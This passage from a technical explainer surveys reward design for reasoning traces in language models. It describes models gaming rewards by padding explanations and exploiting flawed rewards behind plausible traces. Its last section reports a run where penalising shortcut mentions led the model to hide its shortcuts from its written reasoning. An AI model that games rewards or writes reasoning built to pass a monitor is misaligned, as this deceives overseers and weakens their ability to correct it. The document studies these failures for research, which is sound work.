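A trace can also lower the reward just by being there. The untrained models gave the reference answer a higher probability directly after the question than after the question and a trace. An ideal forecaster never does worse on average with more evidence, but these models had little practice answering after their own traces, and the trace put a long stretch of text between the question and the answer. The models could therefore easily gain reward by dropping the trace.

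This explains why the traces shrink but not why they do not grow long again. Kwiatkowski and colleagues suggest that long traces may take longer to learn because it is harder to tell which of their many tokens helped. They see two problems with this explanation: it does not account for the different behaviour of the log and probability rewards on short answers, and it implies that forcing traces to stay long should help. Another possibility is that the network can reason internally while writing a long answer, but not while writing one of only a few tokens. They propose testing this on datasets with answers of intermediate length.

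They tried three remedies. One was a stronger penalty for drifting from the starting model. Another added the term

$$r\cdot\min\{|z|-\ell_0,\,0\},$$

which subtracts $r$ for every token by which the trace falls short of a threshold $\ell_0$, set between 100 and 500. They chose $r$ to cancel roughly what the model gained by shortening its traces in the first 40 steps. Both methods kept the traces longer, but the references became less probable. This is what one would expect if the traces were not yet useful, since the added term rewards tokens regardless of what they contribute.

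The third remedy, a warm start, addressed the cause of the initial drop. The original model generated traces and was then fine-tuned to produce the reference after them, without being trained on the traces themselves. In later training with likelihood rewards, the traces settled at 100 to 200 tokens instead of vanishing, but the model still only matched one fine-tuned without traces. The much longer runs by Tang and colleagues suggest that reasoning on proofs can eventually help enough to justify the extra compute. With a smaller compute budget, it may be better to fine-tune directly on the proofs, without traces.

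### Whether the answer depends on the trace

A trace of several hundred tokens may still be for show. *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning* (April 2026) introduces two measures that can detect this. The first, causal importance, cuts the trace off after $k$ of its $T$ tokens, makes the model answer at once, and records the probability $p_k$ of the answer it gave after the full trace. It then averages the distance between these probabilities and the final one:

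$$\mathrm{CIR}=\frac1T\sum_{k=1}^{T}\mathrm{JS}\big(p_k,\,p_T\big).$$

JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between two yes-or-no distributions, a symmetric relative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence. If the model would have given the same answer with the same probability from the start, the measure is zero. If the probability stays at 0.1 for the first half of the trace and then jumps to 0.9, the divergence is 0.37 nats for the first half and zero for the second, so the average is 0.18. (The 0.37 also appeared above, because the Jensen–Shannon divergence equals the log-score value of learning which of two equally likely beliefs is the right one.)

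The second measure, sufficiency, is whether someone else could get the answer from the trace. The researchers deleted the final answer from the trace and gave the rest to GPT-4o-mini, once with the question and once without it. A trace counts as sufficient if the two answers agree. This test is lenient because a capable reader can fill in missing steps, so a low score is more informative than a high one.

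The main experiment trained Qwen2.5-3B on 40 reasoning tasks, such as geometry, logic puzzles and matrix manipulation, with a rule-based score between 0 and 1 for the final answer. Causal importance fell on 19 tasks and sufficiency fell on 17. On 18 tasks, causal importance ended below 0.1. Traces that were informative before training tended to stay informative, with a rank correlation between the values before and after training of 0.40 for causal importance and 0.62 for sufficiency.

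Higher accuracy did not reliably bring better traces. Both measures rose consistently only on tasks where accuracy improved by more than 50 points. On the matrix task, accuracy improved while the traces shrank to a vague plan that restated the required operations without carrying them out.

To test whether such traces helped, the researchers trained the same model to answer immediately. On tasks where both measures had ended below 0.15, these models were on average about five points more accurate than the ones trained to reason. On the remaining tasks, they were 18 points less accurate. The low scores identified tasks on which the model didn't need its trace, which is good evidence that the measures work.

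Fine-tuning on a small number of good examples improved the traces considerably. For eight tasks with scores near zero, the researchers first fine-tuned the model on explanations written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers, and then trained it on the same outcome reward as before. The table gives approximate values at the end of training.

| Examples | Causal importance | Sufficiency |
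|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.05 | below 0.1 |
| 2 or 8 | 0.18–0.28 | 0.45–0.5 |
| 64 | 0.4 | 0.65 |
| 512 | 0.4 | 0.75 |

Accuracy also rose, from about 30% without examples to 50–63% with the larger sets. The model could evidently learn to reason through these tasks, but outcome rewards alone had not led it to write such traces.

The researchers also tried adding either measure to the reward, a method that needs no expert examples. Training on one measure generally improved the other, and accuracy stayed about the same. A model could raise its sufficiency score by copying the question into the trace, so they measured again after removing paraphrases of the question, and the gains remained. On tasks where the untrained model was almost never right, the added reward did not reliably improve accuracy.

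Rewarding causal importance creates a problem similar to that of the degraded baseline. The model can raise the reward by getting worse at answering from an unfinished trace, or by delaying the decisive step. Comparing attempts within a group doesn't remove this incentive, because each attempt has its own unfinished traces. Designers who use this reward should track the model's accuracy when it has to answer early, and treat a drop as a warning.

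### Reasons that software can check

A trace may influence the answer and still give wrong reasons for it. In most tasks nobody can list all the right reasons, but *Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) describes a task where software can. A model explains why an access-control program allowed or blocked a request. Each request has ten features, such as the user's role and the tool requested, with 124,416 possible combinations. For every decision, the software finds each minimal set of features that is enough to determine it.

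The true score of an explanation is the harmonic mean of its precision and recall, minus penalties for excessive length or a wrong decision. Precision is the share of cited features that matter, and recall is the share of a sufficient set of features that the explanation covers. If three features decide a case and the explanation cites exactly those, it scores 1. If it cites eight features including those three, precision is 0.375, recall is 1, and the score falls to 0.55. A reward for sufficiency alone would give both explanations the maximum score.

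Before training, Arunkumar and colleagues measured each reward's selection error, the probability that it prefers the worse of two explanations, with ties counted as half. They then trained a 4-billion-parameter model for 150 steps on each reward and recorded the true score, which started at 0.731. The table gives both runs where they used two random seeds. A step has no signal when all attempts in a group earn the same reward.

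| Reward | Selection error | True score after training | Features cited late in training | Steps without signal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0 | 0.838 / 0.905 | 3.9 / 3.8 | 11 / 24 |
| Sufficiency | 0.208 | 0.667 / 0.639 | 7.5 / 8.6 | 68 / 51 |
| Recall only | 0.132 | 0.692 | 7.4 | 75 |
| Correct decision only | 0.504 | 0.714 | 4.6 | 137 |
| Exact score, 15% of features misread | 0.143 | 0.678 / 0.648 | 4.3 / 4.5 | 0 / 0 |

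The sufficiency reward taught the model to pad its explanations with extra features. In the first run, the explanations scored 0.940 on that reward, while their true score was 0.667. Word counts did not reveal the padding, because the explanations became slightly shorter even as they cited more features. The recall-only reward also led to padding.

The reward for a correct decision failed differently. Nearly every attempt got the decision right, so all the rewards were equal in 137 of 150 steps and the model learned almost nothing about explaining its decisions. Its true score stayed within sampling error of its starting value. But in a second run with the same kind of reward, a replication on other software, the true score fell as much as it did in the sufficiency run. Explanations are therefore not guaranteed to stay unchanged when the reward stops providing a training signal.

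Using a language model as the judge did no measurable harm. When Claude Haiku identified the cited features, training reached a true score of 0.865, about the same as training on the exact score. The judge rewarded explanations too highly at the start of training, but it mostly ranked them correctly, with a selection error of 0.09. The update depends on differences within a group, so correct rankings matter more than the exact size of each reward. This was a single run, and the judge only had to pick out features, which is easier than grading an essay.

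In ten replication runs with two different models, the sufficiency reward always ended below the exact score, and in seven the gap was more than two standard errors. But the gap was between 0.02 and 0.10, compared with 0.22 in the original runs, and Arunkumar and colleagues could not explain why it was smaller. They also tested the padded explanations on real access policies, where the model cited nearly every feature. Its combined score was the highest of all the variants because citing many features lowers the score only slightly on those policies, so a designer would have seen the problem only by looking at precision separately.

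This result suggests that the sufficiency reward in the April study may also encourage padding, since it does not penalize irrelevant content either. Removing paraphrases of the question rules out one kind of padding, but a trace could still list every fact that might help. However, the exact score compares an explanation with the program that made the decision, not with the model's own process. A model could cite the right features after reaching its verdict in some other way, so this check complements but does not replace a test of causal importance.

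### Leftover reasoning

Reinforcement learning can leave a reasoning trace with text that once correlated with success but no longer serves a purpose. Researchers call this vestigial reasoning, after organs that a species has kept but stopped using. The policy gradient makes every token in a successful attempt more likely, including tokens that had no effect on the answer.

Suppose early in training a model writes "let me check the units" in half of its attempts, mostly when its earlier reasoning is correct. Attempts with the phrase succeed 60% of the time and the others 40%. The average reward is 0.5, so attempts with the phrase have an average advantage of +0.1 and the phrase becomes more common, even if the model never checks any units. Later the model learns to solve these problems every time, with or without the phrase. All rewards are then equal, so the advantages are zero and no update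 removes the phrase. A length penalty would remove it but would also discourage useful steps.

Leftover text may describe a method the model used earlier in training and has since replaced with a faster internal one. It need not be deceptive, but it will mislead a reader who takes it as an account of how the model reached its present answer. The trace may have been leftover text on the tasks in the April study where it had almost no influence and a model without a trace did just as well.

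The evidence for these failures comes from rewards for correct outcomes. The April study used rule-based scores, and the run that stopped learning in the November experiment used a binary score. The same argument applies to likelihood rewards, which also don't depend on whether the model used the steps it wrote. But the failures may occur at different rates, because the updates differ in two ways.

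Different attempts at a problem rarely get the same log-likelihood reward. If every attempt gives a correct answer, a binary reward provides no signal, but an attempt that gives the reference answer a probability of 0.99 still gets 0.02 more log reward than one that gives it 0.97. Training can therefore keep removing text that slightly distracts the model, which is consistent with the disappearance of traces on proofs. The supervised part of the log reward, which acts even after a mistaken trace, could also weaken the answer's dependence on the trace faster than a binary reward would. Trace lengths alone can't show which effect is stronger.

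A designer can test whether the written reasoning helps by computing the log-likelihood of the reference answer after each tenth of the trace, which takes about ten forward passes and no sampling. If the likelihood is high from the start and stays there, the trace contributed nothing to the reward. A gradual rise suggests that the steps help. A jump in the last tenth may mean that the model worked out the answer there, or only that it wrote down an answer it had already settled on. To tell which, the designer can make the model answer just before the jump and see whether it gives the same answer.

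### Rewards on the trace itself

If a reward for the answer doesn't secure useful reasoning, a designer may want to reward the trace as well. One option is to reward traces that help predict the model's own output. Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, estimate the mutual information between trace and output from a group of $G$ attempts. For attempt $i$, with trace $z_i$ and output $o_i$, the estimate is

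$$\hat I_i=\log\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x,z_i)-\log\frac1G\sum_{k=1}^{G}\pi_\theta(o_i\mid x,z_k).$$

They divide this by the length of the output and cap it so that it cannot dominate the rest of the reward. If a one-token output has a probability of 0.9 after its own trace and 0.1 after each of 15 others, the average is 0.15 and the estimate is $\log(0.9/0.15)=\log 6=1.79$. If the output is equally probable after every trace, the estimate is zero. The formula resembles a log-likelihood gain, but it uses the model's own output in place of the reference answer, so it does not measure whether the output is right.

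Mutual information also cannot exceed the uncertainty about the output, so a model that always gives the same correct answer gets no reward from this term, however good its reasoning. It could get more reward by varying its answers and stating each one in the trace first. Anwar and colleagues limit this incentive by adding a task reward in some experiments and a penalty for changing the output distribution in others. They acknowledge that a trace could simply give the answer in advance, but report that this did not happen in their runs.

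One experiment began with a version of GPT-OSS-120B trained to reason briefly. That training had cut its median trace from 886 tokens to 256 with no loss of accuracy on difficult science questions. But a judge model rated how much of the reasoning needed to reproduce the output appeared in the traces, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the average fell from 0.89 to 0.74. Training on mutual information, without any task reward, raised the rating to 0.86 with a median of 598 tokens, or to 0.81 with 341 tokens under a stronger penalty. Accuracy barely changed.

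More informative traces were longer in this experiment, so penalising length works against the mutual-information reward. The relation does not always hold, since Qwen3-32B wrote shorter traces after similar training on a different set of prompts.

Anwar and colleagues prove that positive mutual information between a trace and an output is necessary, but not sufficient, for the trace to help anyone predict a property of the output. A trace that reveals which variable names a program will use shares information with the program, but it may not reveal whether the program solves the problem or merely passes the tests. In two of their tasks, a flawed reward alone led to traces that read like genuine attempts, with correct intermediate steps, while the outputs exploited the flaw.

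Penalising unwanted statements in a trace is riskier. A model can avoid the penalty by giving up the behaviour or by no longer mentioning it, and only the second lets it keep any reward the behaviour brings. More generally, any training pressure on the content of a trace can teach a model to write reasoning that passes a monitor while doing something else.

Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) describes an accidental case of this in a small training run, separate from any production model, where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the written reasoning. According to the passage quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, terms associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning during training, while features that indicate shortcuts became 26% more frequent in the solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning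 them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

If shortcuts increased in proportion to those features, there were 126 at the end for every 100 at the start, and the number the model didn't mention rose from 11 to 46. Someone who judged the run only by the model's reasoning would have thought the penalty was working. In a comparable run where the penalty was calculated without the reasoning, the model mentioned shortcuts about as often at the end as at the start. This is evidence that the penalty made the model mention shortcuts less often, although the comparison involves only two runs.

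To avoid this, a designer can penalize only the finished solution, where the shortcut causes harm, and keep the reasoning trace as evidence of how the model arrived at the shortcut.
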